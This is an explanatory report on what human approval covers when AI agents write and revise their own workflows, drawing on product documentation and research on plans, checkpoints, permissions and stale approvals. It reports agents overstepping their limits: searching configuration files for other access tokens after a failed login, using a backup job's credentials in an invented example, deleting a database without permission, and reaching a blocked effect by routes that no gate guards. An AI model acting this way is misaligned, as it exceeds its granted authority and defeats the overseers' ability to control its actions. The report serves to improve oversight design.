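# What a human overseer approves when an AI agent generates its own workflow

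## Agents that write their own workflow, and what a person can approve

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools may run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web or send messages, so an agent's mistake can delete a file or leak a password, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually affects only the text on the screen. Most agent software therefore lets a person approve some of what the agent does. But agents now choose many of their steps while they work, so an agent may later do something that was not in the plan a person approved.

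### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the scaffold, first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, general instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies either with text or with a request for a tool call, which is one action such as running a command. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. The cycle ends when the model replies with text alone.

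Anthropic's developer documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a Claude model is asked to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model first runs the tests and finds three failures. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and, once all three pass, reports the fix in a sentence. The model had no edit to show anyone until it had seen the failures and read the code. A larger request, such as restructuring a login module, can take dozens of tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and says it can make hundreds of calls between one user message and the next. He adds that the main output is often the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine, rather than its closing message.

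A person who refuses a tool call blocks that action but doesn't cancel the agent's goal. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The prompt also grows with every result, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Near the limit, the scaffold replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists prohibitions among the details that can get lost. Suppose someone approves a task on condition that the agent leave the billing records alone. Hours later, that condition may be missing from the prompt, unless the person put it in the file of lasting rules that the scaffold sends with every request.

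### Plans, subagents and replanning

Before they begin, many agents write a plan that states their intended steps. Codex has a dedicated tool that the model can call during the run to update its plan. The agent loop executes tool calls without checking them against the plan, unless the developers add such a check.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that ties the work more closely to the plan. Each plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit, and no work starts until the user accepts it. During the run, a lead agent checks at every round whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs changing. If it does, the system sends the user a new plan for approval. But a model determines when a new plan is needed, so if the lead agent treats an unexpected action as part of the current step, the user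 gets no new plan to review.

Mozannar and colleagues chose to express plans in ordinary language. They acknowledge that a Python program would allow far more flexibility but would be harder for users to understand. One of their sample steps tells an agent to search a paper archive by keyword and gather details of the papers. That step is easy to follow, but it leaves the agent to decide how many searches to run and which pages to open.

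An agent can also hand part of the work to subagents, each with its own prompt and loop. In Anthropic's software, a subagent returns only its final response to the agent that started it. The main agent therefore has only a summary of that part of the work, so a user who asks it what happened gets a secondhand account.

### Workflows fixed in advance and workflows written during the run

A workflow is the whole structure of a run: the steps, their order, the tools, and who or what does each step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems whose path people wrote in code beforehand, and contrasts these with agents that direct their own process. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) use the word for both kinds of system in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of research on them, and ask when the structure is determined.

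A workflow is fixed if its structure is decided before anyone uses the system. It may still contain branches. A rule such as "if the search fails, retry once" counts as fixed because somebody wrote it in advance. A workflow is dynamic if the system selects, writes or changes part of the structure for the current run. The system may do this once, just before the work begins, or repeatedly during the work, for instance by starting a new agent after an error.

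What a reviewer has to look at depends on when the workflow is written. People can check a fixed workflow once, before deployment, and later runs stay within the structure they checked, although the model's output at each step will vary. If a model writes the workflow just before the run, the reviewer has a complete structure to read, but a new one for every task. If the workflow changes during the run, the reviewer can read only the first version beforehand, because the later changes do not exist yet. Even a complete structure may not show everything the agents will do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can write a script that coordinates many subagents, and a user who reads the script beforehand still does not see the tool calls that each subagent will choose.

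Developers have good reasons to accept this. *Building effective agents* recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix the path in advance. In programming, for example, the number of files that need changing depends on the task. Yue and colleagues add that fixed workflows become brittle when tools change or when a case arises that the designers did not foresee. A reviewer would not have foreseen that case either, so the unpredictability that makes a dynamic workflow necessary is also largely what makes it hard to approve. But for repetitive work with stable tools, the survey finds that a fixed workflow is often enough, and is cheaper and easier to debug. An organisation can still review the process for such work once and rely on that review.

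Aviation researchers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, defined management by consent as an arrangement in which the automation works toward its goals on its own but needs its manager's agreement before each new phase of flight and before certain critical procedures. He held that the consent must be informed and warned that it could become perfunctory. The airline pilots who answered the survey *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred this arrangement, though less so under time pressure. Pilots know the phases of a flight before take-off, whereas an agent that writes its own workflow also decides where one phase ends and the next begins.

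### What a person can approve

The broadest thing a person can approve is the goal. Typing a request authorises the agent to pursue it, but leaves the agent to decide how and often how far to go. In an example adapted from its internal incident log, Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

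Approving a plan narrows how the agent can carry out the task. The person sees the intended steps in order and can remove or add one. Approval does not settle which commands will carry out each step, which accounts and files they will use, or what the agent will do when a step fails.

A permission prompt covers a single tool call. The person can see the exact command and its arguments, but may not see the course of action it belongs to or what it will cause. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, stresses that the action a model selects differs from the permission the system ends up exercising. One click can confirm a destructive operation, and one shell command can carry authority over files, networks and running programs. The state of the software may also have changed since the agent last observed it.

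A run can contain many calls, so designers usually filter which ones a person sees. Magentic-UI always requests approval before uploading a file but never before scrolling a page. A button click may or may not be reversible, so a second model decides whether the person needs to see it.

A standing permission lets an agent make a whole class of tool calls without asking for approval. In Anthropic's software, for example, the rule `Bash(npm *)` permits commands that begin with npm, a tool for managing JavaScript packages. The person who writes such a rule decides what sort of action may run, but not how often, in what order or for what purpose. A person can also have a model judge tool calls in their place, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August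 2026, unless users had set a different default.

Finally, the person can inspect the finished result, such as changed code, a report or a booking, and accept it or send it back. Magentic-UI users can check a final answer by reviewing the agent's actions or asking follow-up questions. The person may still accept a good result that the agent reached by unacceptable means, and rejecting a result does not by itself undo the actions the agent took to produce it.

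An audit log lets others establish later what an agent did and on whose authority. An action can be logged whether or not anyone agreed to it, so logging an action is not the same as approving it.

### An invented example: moving a customer table

The following case is invented. Someone at a small company asks an agent to move the customer table of a database to a new host and remove what is no longer needed. The agent proposes a plan:

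1. Copy the customer table to the new host.
2. Check that the copy matches the original.
3. Switch the application to the new host.
4. Remove what is no longer needed.

The person approves these four lines, and the agent then makes 60 tool calls. At the 19th, the new host rejects the agent's login because the password in the project's settings is out of date. The agent searches other configuration files, finds the nightly backup job's credentials, logs in with those and carries on. Nobody saw this added step. Anthropic describes a similar real case in which an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

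People could disagree about whether the goal covers the step. Moving a table to a host requires logging in to that host, and people who ask for a result usually accept the ordinary steps needed to get it. But somebody set up those credentials for making backups, and the person who asked for the move may not have the authority to allow their use for anything else.

The plan does not settle the matter, because line 1 requires a login without specifying which one. It could be read as allowing any login that works, or only the one the agent had when the person approved the plan. In a system like Magentic-UI, much would depend on whether the lead agent treated the failed login as a reason to make a new plan or to try line 1 again.

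Line 4 illustrates a reason to prefer the strict reading. Suppose the original login could access only the customer table, but the backup job's credentials open both hosts and can delete any table there. When the person approved line 4, the agent could have deleted only the customer table if it guessed wrong about what was "no longer needed". After the added step, with the wording of line 4 unchanged, a wrong guess could lead it to delete every table on both hosts.

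A permission prompt for the second login would have let a person approve or refuse that login, provided they understood the request. They would have seen a database command that takes its password from an unfamiliar file, perhaps as the twentieth request of the morning. The search before it might not have raised a prompt, because Anthropic's own example of tools to allow in advance consists of tools for reading and searching files. If the person had refused the login, the agent might have looked for a third set of credentials.

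With standing permissions, the whole step could run without a person seeing it. One rule lets the agent read files and another lets it run the database program, and neither distinguishes one credential from another. The rules therefore permit the step, though their author may never have considered it. An automated reviewer might have stopped the agent here, since Anthropic gives searching for access tokens as an example of what its own reviewer should block.

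When the person looks at the result, the table is in place, the rows match and the application works. Accepting the result doesn't show that they approved the agent's use of the credentials, unless its closing message mentions them. If the company logs every tool call, the search and the login are among the 60 entries. Someone who finds them can change the backup job's password and check what line 4 removed, but the entries are not evidence that anyone agreed to the step.

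## Product documentation on plan approval

Product documentation is good evidence of what a person sees on the approval screen and what the software permits once they approve the plan. It is weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because it describes the behaviour the company intends. Documentation for AI agents also goes out of date quickly, since companies keep changing how plan approval works.

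### The approval prompt for a dynamic workflow

In May 2026 Anthropic launched dynamic workflows for Claude Code. For a large task, the model writes a script in JavaScript, and separate software runs it in the background. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the script contains the loops, branches and intermediate results. It can't read files or run commands itself, so it starts subagents to do the work. The script also determines which subagent starts next, which the model would otherwise decide turn by turn.

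These runs can be very large. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The project took eleven days from first commit to merge and produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust. In one workflow, hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. Nobody could have approved that work one tool call at a time, so approval of the workflow as a whole matters a good deal.

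A user can ask for a workflow in ordinary words or by typing the keyword "ultracode". Until version 2.1.210 of Claude Code, the author of a pull request comment could also trigger a workflow by including the keyword, if other software relayed the comment to the agent. Users can also turn on a setting, also called ultracode, that lets the model decide which tasks need a workflow. The model may then turn one request into several workflows in a row.

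The approval prompt in the terminal lists the planned phases of the run. The person can start the run, cancel it, or read the raw script before deciding. For a workflow that already has a name, such as a saved one, they can also start it and tell Claude Code not to ask again in that project. Anthropic does not offer this last choice for a script the model has just written. In the desktop app, the person sees the workflow's name, the list of phases and a warning about usage.

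Someone who doesn't ask for the script therefore bases their decision on the phases. A phase is a title that the script gives to a group of subagents, and Claude Code uses these titles to organize its progress display. Anthropic doesn't describe any check that the subagents under a title do what the title suggests.

Whether the prompt appears depends on the session's permission mode, which determines what actions need a person's consent. The table combines the rules for workflows with the general description of each mode in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

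| Permission mode | What runs without a permission prompt | When Claude Code asks about a workflow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Reading files | Every run, unless the person has opted out for that named workflow |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Every run, with the same exception |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to an automated reviewer | First launch only, or never if ultracode is on |
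| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Never |
| Non-interactive use, where another program starts the agent | Depends on the mode and rules set in advance | Never |

The row for auto mode probably affects the most people, because auto mode is the default on three of Anthropic's paid plans and the company recommends it for workflows. The prompt at the first launch shows one workflow, but any approval is saved in the user's settings, and later workflows start without a prompt. Someone might approve a workflow in June that uses four subagents to look for broken links in a help page. If they ask for a migration in November and the model writes a script that starts 300 subagents, the run starts immediately.

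When ultracode is on, auto mode skips even the first prompt. Anthropic reasons that turning on the setting already opts a person in to large runs. In non-interactive use, launching a workflow follows the same permission rules as any other tool call, and the rule `Workflow` allows every workflow to start.

### The audit-routes script

Anthropic prints a short sample script named audit-routes. It examines a web application's route handlers, the pieces of code that answer requests to particular addresses, and looks for any that fail to check who is making the request. In outline, the script does the following:

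1. Start one subagent to list the TypeScript files in the folder `src/routes/`.
2. For each file in that list, start one subagent to audit it.
3. Return the audits, leaving out any empty results.

The run uses one subagent to list the files and another to audit each file, so a folder of 180 files takes 181 subagents and a folder of 12 takes 13. The script doesn't include the number or names of the files, because the list doesn't exist until the first subagent returns it. The script also doesn't name any phases, so a list of phases would be little help to the person approving it.

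A careful person could count the files in the folder before approving. But the script relies on the list that the subagent returns, so if that subagent misses a subfolder, no other subagent will audit the handlers in it.

Claude Code limits a run to 1,000 subagents, with no more than 16 working at the same time by default. It also advises the model to aim for fewer than ten subagents, or fewer than five on the cheapest paid plan, but the model can use more when the request calls for it. Once a run has scheduled more than 25 subagents, a warning normally appears on its progress line. An audit of 180 files would set off that warning, but only after the person had approved the run, and the run would continue.

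The script is still worth reading because it shows details that a list of phases would not. In this script, one subagent audits each file and no other subagent checks its findings, although one of the sample requests in the same manual includes such a check. In step 3, the script also drops the empty result of any audit that fails permanently. If 5 of the 180 audits fail this way, the script returns the other 175 results without noting which files are missing. Someone could find the failures in the progress view, but a person who reads only the final report might believe that the agents had audited every file.

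The person also can't approve the list of files before the audits begin. A workflow pauses on its own only when a subagent needs a permission or when the account reaches its usage limit. For sign-off between stages, Anthropic advises running each stage as its own workflow. The person would run the listing first, read the 180 names, and then start the audits with that list as input, so they would know the number of subagents before agreeing to start them.

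### What the subagents may do

Approving a workflow lets the script start. Each subagent's tool calls still go through the session's permission rules, and Claude Code sets the subagent's permission mode by its general rules for subagents. An instruction to "audit" a file doesn't itself prevent a subagent from changing it. An edit would raise a permission prompt in Manual mode but would normally go through without one in accept-edits mode.

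To avoid prompts during a long run, Anthropic suggests granting standing permissions beforehand for the tools that the subagents need. With 180 subagents, even one prompt each would mean 180 interruptions. But this moves much of the control from the approval of the workflow to the standing permissions, which may also stay in force after the run ends.

In auto mode, an automated reviewer checks each subagent's task before it starts, its actions as it works and its full history at the end. The reviewer does not count the script's instructions to a subagent as requests from the user, because the script computed that text. This matters for actions that require a specific request from the user. For example, the reviewer stops an agent from changing where a repository sends its code unless the user named the new destination. A destination that appears only in the script's instructions would presumably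 not qualify, even if the user had read that line and approved it.

### Plan mode and editable plans

Claude Code also has plan mode, a simpler arrangement for work that doesn't need a script. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan in ordinary text. Anthropic says the software blocks edits to the code until the person approves the plan. Before approving it, the person can edit the plan in a text editor or tell the agent to keep planning.

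A person can approve a plan in two main ways. One switches the session to auto mode, where that is available, and the other has the person review each edit individually. A single answer therefore accepts the plan and also changes which tool calls may run. The software enforces the change of mode, but Anthropic describes no step that compares later edits with the accepted plan. Suppose a plan names three files, and the person approves it with auto mode. The agent can then edit a fourth file in the same working directory without prompting the person, and in most cases without a check by the automated reviewer, because auto mode allows ordinary edits in that directory.

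The ban on editing during planning has varied in strength. For *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined the software and found that the agent still had its file-editing tools in plan mode. It was kept from changing the code only by an instruction, with recurring reminders, to edit just the plan. Anthropic now says the software blocks edits, except in sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. In those sessions the agent is still told not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through. A user who sees "plan mode on" at the bottom of the screen can't tell from those words whether the software is blocking edits or the agent has only been told not to make them.

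Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype keeps using the plan after the user accepts it, and its lead agent can send the user a revised version during the run. In Claude Code, approval instead ends plan mode, and a user who wants another plan returns to that mode.

When an agent revises its plan, it may also be unclear which version the person approved. fal documents an agent that presents its plans as cards with version numbers. When the agent makes a new plan in a later turn, a new card appears and the old one stays in the chat, marked as superseded. Plannotator, a project that makes software for reviewing agents' plans, advises users to treat a changed plan as a new proposal, look at what changed and decide again. However, if the agent changes course without updating its plan, the user has no second version to compare.

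### Plans that go ahead unless someone objects

Some products treat a lack of response as approval. Google's coding agent Jules shows the user its intended approach, the steps and any assumptions it has made. The user can ask for changes or click to approve. But if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan automatically, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google doesn't say how long the timer runs.

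Cognition's agent Devin had a shorter and more definite timer. As of July 2026, Cognition's *Interactive Planning* gave a default wait of thirty seconds, after which Devin proceeded with its plan. A user could change the setting or click "Wait for my approval", which Cognition recommended for complex tasks. At a fairly ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a user can read 120 words in thirty seconds. Devin's detailed plans often included code excerpts with links to their sources, so a user who wanted to check a plan would usually have had to stop the timer first.

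Cognition has since reorganised planning, and its release notes for 13 November 2026 list Plan among the modes for asking questions, separate from the modes in which Devin acts as an agent. Cognition describes a plan mode with no countdown in Devin Local, a related product. The user leaves that mode by clicking a button marked Implement, agreeing to the agent's request to leave, or switching to the coding mode by hand.

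There is a reasonable case for a timer. A person may start a task and go home, and an agent that waits for an answer would get nothing done overnight. Jules also works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine, so a bad plan may do little more than waste effort, provided the task doesn't affect other systems. But a plan can then count as approved even though nobody looked at it. Anyone who later relies on that approval would need to know whether a person gave it or the timer ran out.

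Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines every plan that doesn't require a person's approval. The company reports that task failures fell by 9.5%, but doesn't give the initial failure rate. The reduction is useful, but it doesn't measure consent. A second agent may well notice that a step won't work, but it is less able to notice that the user wanted something else, unless the request makes that clear.

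### Terraform's saved plan

Terraform is a HashiCorp tool that engineers use to set up servers and other cloud infrastructure. It is not an AI agent, but it ties approval to action much more tightly than the agent products do. Engineers write a description of what should exist, and Terraform compares this with the state, its record of what already exists, to work out what to create, change or delete.

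The first example plan in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* lists each object with its settings, then ends with a count of 4 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy. Terraform labels some values, such as an object's identifier, "known after apply" because they won't exist until it has created the object.

The tutorial then changes one secret value in the description, and the count becomes 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy. Terraform can't update the affected object in place, so it has to delete the object and create a new one. The plan marks the setting that forces the replacement. An engineer who expected a small edit can see the deletion in time to stop it.

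The engineer can save the plan to a file and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing it the saved file as approval and carries out the listed operations without prompting for confirmation. It accepts no new planning options at that point because the file already contains the results of the planning decisions, so an engineer who wants something different needs a new plan.

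Terraform also checks whether its records, called the state, have changed since it made the plan. Each version of the state has a serial number, which goes up when Terraform saves a new version, and an identifier called the lineage, which stays the same across versions. A contributor to HashiCorp's forum explains in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* that the plan file includes both values from the state on which Terraform based it. Before applying the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and requires both values to match. If an engineer saves a plan at serial 41 and a colleague then applies another change, which takes the state to 42, Terraform will reject the engineer's plan as stale.

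The check is sometimes stricter than users would like. The person who opened the forum thread reported that Terraform had rejected a plan even though the content of the state had not changed. The check can also miss a real change, because it compares versions of Terraform's own record. If somebody changes a server directly through the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays the same until Terraform records the change.

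The file also does not prove that a person read the plan, because an automated process can pass the file to Terraform. HashiCorp's hosted service partly addresses this by requiring someone to confirm a saved plan before the service applies it, even where it applies other plans automatically.

### Why agents can't easily copy it

Terraform can offer this guarantee because it can choose all its operations before it runs any of them. Each operation is one of a few known kinds and applies to a particular object, and Terraform chooses the operations based on a description and a record that it can read in advance. The values marked "known after apply" are missing details of operations that the plan already lists. In the first example, the engineer knows that there will be four new objects but not what their identifiers will be.

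In audit-routes, the missing value is the list of files, and the number of subagents depends on it. Each subagent's next step depends on what it finds in its file. The same is true of the agent in the earlier example that had to fix failing tests. Such an agent would have to do most of the task before it could give a complete list of changes for approval.

Staleness is also harder to define for an agent. Terraform has a single record to compare, whereas an agent may depend on files, websites, accounts and messages from other people. Some of these will change during almost any run, often because of the agent's own work. If every change cancelled the approval, the person would have to approve new plans repeatedly, but if no change did, the agent could carry out a plan that no longer made sense. Salesforce leaves this to judgement, writing in the documentation for its own plan mode that the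 plan "may need adjustment" if someone changes the project between approval and execution.

In some products, the plan specifies part of what the agent will do. Notion, an app for documents and databases, has an agent that usually includes in its plans a preview of what will change, such as the pages it will edit. This gives the person a definite set of pages to check, though not necessarily the exact wording of the edits. A Claude Code script also determines more than a prose plan does, because the runtime follows the script's loops and branches as written, but it leaves the subagents' choices open.

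An agent that works on files can come closer to Terraform by doing the work first in a separate copy. The differences between the copy and the original then form a closed list of changes, which a person can review and other software can apply exactly. After the Bun translation, for instance, an overnight workflow looked for unnecessary copying of data and opened a separate pull request for each improvement, leaving the final review for later. With this method the reviewer approves a result rather than a plan, and it works only if nothing important happens outside the copy.

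### Reading the plan and keeping to it

A manual can show that users are able to open the raw script, but not how many do, or whether they would notice the step that drops failed audits. Ronacher had hardly used Claude Code's plan mode before he examined it. He preferred to give the agent nearly all permissions and had found plan mode's extra approval requests annoying. This is only one case, but it shows that even an expert user may skip a safeguard that the manual describes in detail.

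The same limit applies to what the agent does after approval. Notion tells users that once they approve a plan, the agent will make the changes it described. HashiCorp makes a similar promise for Terraform, but its documentation explains how the program carries out a stored list of operations. Notion's help page and Anthropic's account of plan mode describe no comparable mechanism for holding an agent to its plan. To find out how closely agents follow their plans, researchers have to compare the plans with what the agents did.

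## Product documentation on checkpoints

Developers use "checkpoint" to mean either an approval gate, where the run stops until a person responds, or a saved state, from which the software can resume the run or return to an earlier point. A run can save its state dozens of times without stopping for a person, so a company that advertises checkpoints may be offering crash recovery but no human review.

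In LangGraph, a library for building agents, a checkpoint is a saved state. Developers write the agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code that may call a model, a tool or both. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, gives the example of a graph that runs node A and then node B. LangGraph saves four checkpoints without stopping the run: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B.

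### How LangGraph pauses for approval

To add a gate, a developer calls a function named `interrupt` inside a node. LangChain describes what happens next:

1. The node passes `interrupt` the material that the person should see.
2. LangGraph stops the node, saves the state and hands the material to the application, which displays it.
3. The run waits, indefinitely if necessary.
4. The person approves, rejects or edits, and the application returns the answer together with the run's identifier.
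5. LangGraph loads the saved state and starts the node again from its beginning. This time `interrupt` returns the person's answer, and the code continues past it.

The gate depends on the saved state, because the run could not wait over a weekend without it. LangGraph can also keep checkpoints in the computer's working memory, but LangChain warns that they disappear when the program restarts. A run waiting for approval would also be lost.

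The developer decides what the person sees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026) advises other developers to display the tool's name and actual arguments, not the model's explanation, because the model that chose the action also wrote the explanation. In his example, the application looks up the order and displays "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". A reviewer would immediately see that the refund is too large, but could easily miss the error if shown a sentence about processing the customer's refund instead.

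### Why a step can happen twice

Restarting the node from its beginning repeats everything before the gate. Suppose a node emails a customer that a refund is under review, asks a manager to approve the refund and then pays it. When the manager answers, the node starts again and the customer gets a second email. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the gate or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "under review" is idempotent, unlike sending an email. In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer objected that splitting nodes for this reason felt like needless boilerplate.

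The repetition can also undermine the approval. Suppose a model drafts a letter at the start of a node and the manager approves it. When the run resumes, the model drafts the letter again, perhaps differently, and the code sends the new version, which nobody has read. Developers can prevent this by wrapping the model call in what LangChain's *Durable execution* calls a task, whose stored result LangGraph reuses. Answers can also be matched to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches them to `interrupt` calls by order alone. If a node contains two questions and skips the first when it restarts, the answer to the first question goes to the second.

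An action after the gate can also happen twice. If a node makes a payment and crashes before LangGraph records that it has finished, a retry can pay again. The usual defence is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* that generating a new key for the retry defeats the purpose. It recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request. But if a model rewords the request when retrying, the key changes. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reported problems with the side effects of tool calls in all of them. It found none that guaranteed a call would take effect exactly once.

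### How an approval goes stale

*Approved Too Late* (2026), which concerns actions approved by a model, distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when checked from whether the approval is still valid when the action happens. The same distinction applies to a person's approval. The following timeline, with invented times, returns to the company that is moving its customer table:

- **09:00** The agent finds that no application uses the old table and asks to delete it.
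- **09:10** The manager sees the same evidence and approves.
- **09:20** A colleague discovers a fault on the new host and switches the application back to the old one, so new customers go into the old table.
- **09:30** The agent finishes another task and deletes the old table.

The agent ran exactly the command that the manager approved, but her reason for approving it no longer held. The agent could also have changed its plan at 09:25, deciding that deleting the whole old database was simpler and treating her approval as covering that.

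Tying the approval to exact arguments would stop the agent from deleting the database, but not from deleting the table. An approval that expired after 15 minutes would have blocked the table's deletion at 09:30, but not at 09:21. If the software had checked immediately before the deletion that no application was using the table, it would have blocked the deletion at either time.

Agent products can fail even to tie an approval to an exact action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the person or running it in a different directory. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change. For example, a product still ran an approved script after someone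 had rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the counts don't show how common such failures are across agents.

Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain's ready-made approval software by changing the relevant facts or permissions while a request was waiting for approval. The software carried out all 28 affected writes without checking again. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so even a careful model could not have intervened. LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock and policies after a long pause, but developers have to add that step themselves.

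A second check just before the action still leaves a short gap. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, such checks caught approvals that had already lapsed but missed those withdrawn between the check and the write. His own system, CommitGate, closes most of the gap by issuing an expiring, single-use permit for one exact change. The service that makes the change uses up the permit in the same operation. Withdrawing approval after CommitGate has issued the permit may still be too late, so the permit needs to expire quickly.

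Designers also have to decide which changes should cancel an approval. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the version of its record has changed, even if the change is harmless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this kind of rule on a test database. In 1,600 scripted cases where something harmless changed before the action, a version check blocked 80% of the actions, while a check of only the facts that made the action safe blocked none. Neither check let an unsafe write through under the conditions the researchers had declared in advance, but the second missed all five extra hazards they had left off its list. The designer of the second kind of check must therefore know which facts matter, which is difficult when the agent invents the action during the run.

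An agent can make an approval stale by acting on it. In Santos-Grueiro's study, five models each grouped two changes to a support ticket, and a person's approval covered both at version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, so the strict check refused the second, though the person may well have wanted both.

### Resuming a Claude Code workflow

Claude Code saves the result of each subagent in a workflow, so a user can stop a run and relaunch it. On a relaunch, Claude Code goes through the subagents in the order they originally started. It reuses the saved results of those that finished normally and restarts any that were still running when the user stopped the workflow. But if a subagent failed or its prompt has changed, Claude Code reruns it and every later one.

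Anthropic gives an example with subagents A, B, C and D, started in that order. If B fails, a relaunch returns A's saved result and runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. Claude Code also treats it as a failure if the user stops only B. Changing the order in the script to A, C, B, D also makes the last three run again. LangGraph, by contrast, keeps the results of C and D if B, C and D are nodes running in parallel in the same step and only B fails.

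When C and D only read files, repeating them wastes time and money. But if C had emailed 40 customers before the relaunch, those customers may receive the email twice, because C starts over with the same task.

It isn't clear whether the first approval covers this second run. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts for approval of every run, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether a relaunch counts as a new one. In auto mode, an earlier approval lets later launches start without a prompt. A standing permission that allowed the first 40 emails would also allow the next 40.

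The approval is best read as covering the work that remains undone, including another attempt at B. It doesn't cover a second email to any customer, because the person agreed to one each. Showing them the original prompt again would help little, because the script and its phases haven't changed. They would need to see what C and D had already done. LangGraph does prompt for approval again when a user replays a run from a checkpoint before the gate. But according to LangChain's *Use time travel*, the replay also repeats the model calls and requests to other services after that checkpoint.

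### What rolling back can undo

Claude Code also saves files before each of the user's prompts, and the command `/rewind` restores them. Anthropic lists several kinds of change that `/rewind` does not cover. The first three rows of the table are based on that list, and the others show common effects outside the user's files.

| What the agent did | Does `/rewind` undo it? | What else may help |
| :- | :- | :- |
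| Edited a file with its editing tools | Usually | Version control |
| Changed a file with a shell command | No | Version control, if it holds the earlier file |
| Edited a file through a subagent | Usually not | Version control |
| Sent a message | No | A correction |
| Made a payment | No | A refund |
| Deleted a backup | No | Another copy, if one exists |

`/rewind` can restore a file that an agent overwrote with its editing tool, but not one it overwrote with a shell command. In a dynamic workflow, subagents do the editing, so `/rewind` will usually undo little of it.

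Outside the user's files, people can only try to compensate for what an agent did. As the software blog tianpan.co (2026) points out, a customer who receives a correction has already read the first email. Researchers have given this problem little attention. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents. A deleted database is recoverable if a copy survives. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) recounts how a coding tool from the company Replit deleted a database without permission in July 2025 and Replit's checkpoints eventually reversed the deletion. An agent that was also able to delete the saved copies could have prevented this recovery.

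### Where designers put the gates

Designers commonly place approval gates according to how much harm an action could do and whether it can be undone. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but the operator gets a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval.

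AWS sets a different threshold in its security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Reading needs no approval, but even a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. An agent could change the label on a support ticket by itself under the first scheme but would need approval under AWS's. The difference matters because too many requests lead to rubber-stamp approvals, as AWS warns.

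The security guidance also differs from some of the products. If no reviewer answers in time, AWS recommends trying another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Google's Jules eventually goes ahead instead. AWS recommends limiting a standing permission to a specific command, form of input or resource. It advises against approving every future operation of one type, which the rule `Workflow` does in Claude Code. It also recommends that fixed rules ultimately determine an action's risk, because hostile text on a web page could cause a model to classify a dangerous action as harmless. AWS gives no measurements of how well these recommendations work.

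Designers can judge risk by the tool or by what the agent does with it. tianpan.co's *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026) bases the classification on the tool, since nobody can unsend an email, whatever the task. Holloran would let an agent email the person who made the request but would require approval for new recipients or bulk messages. His approach needs more code, but reviewers don't have to approve every routine reply.

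One objection to both approaches is that an agent that writes its own steps can reach the same effect by a route with no gate. Suppose a company puts a gate on a tool called `delete_table`. The agent could send the same command through a general database tool, write a script that sends it, or overwrite every row. It might do this without trying to evade the gate, because models often try another approach when one fails. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, software blocked agents from publishing code to the live system after they had lost approval. In 11 of 12 runs, agents using the three strongest models published it to a test system instead. This was legitimate because the instructions named that alternative and it had its own approval. But if there had been an unguarded route to the live system, agents that kept trying in the same way could have bypassed the gate.

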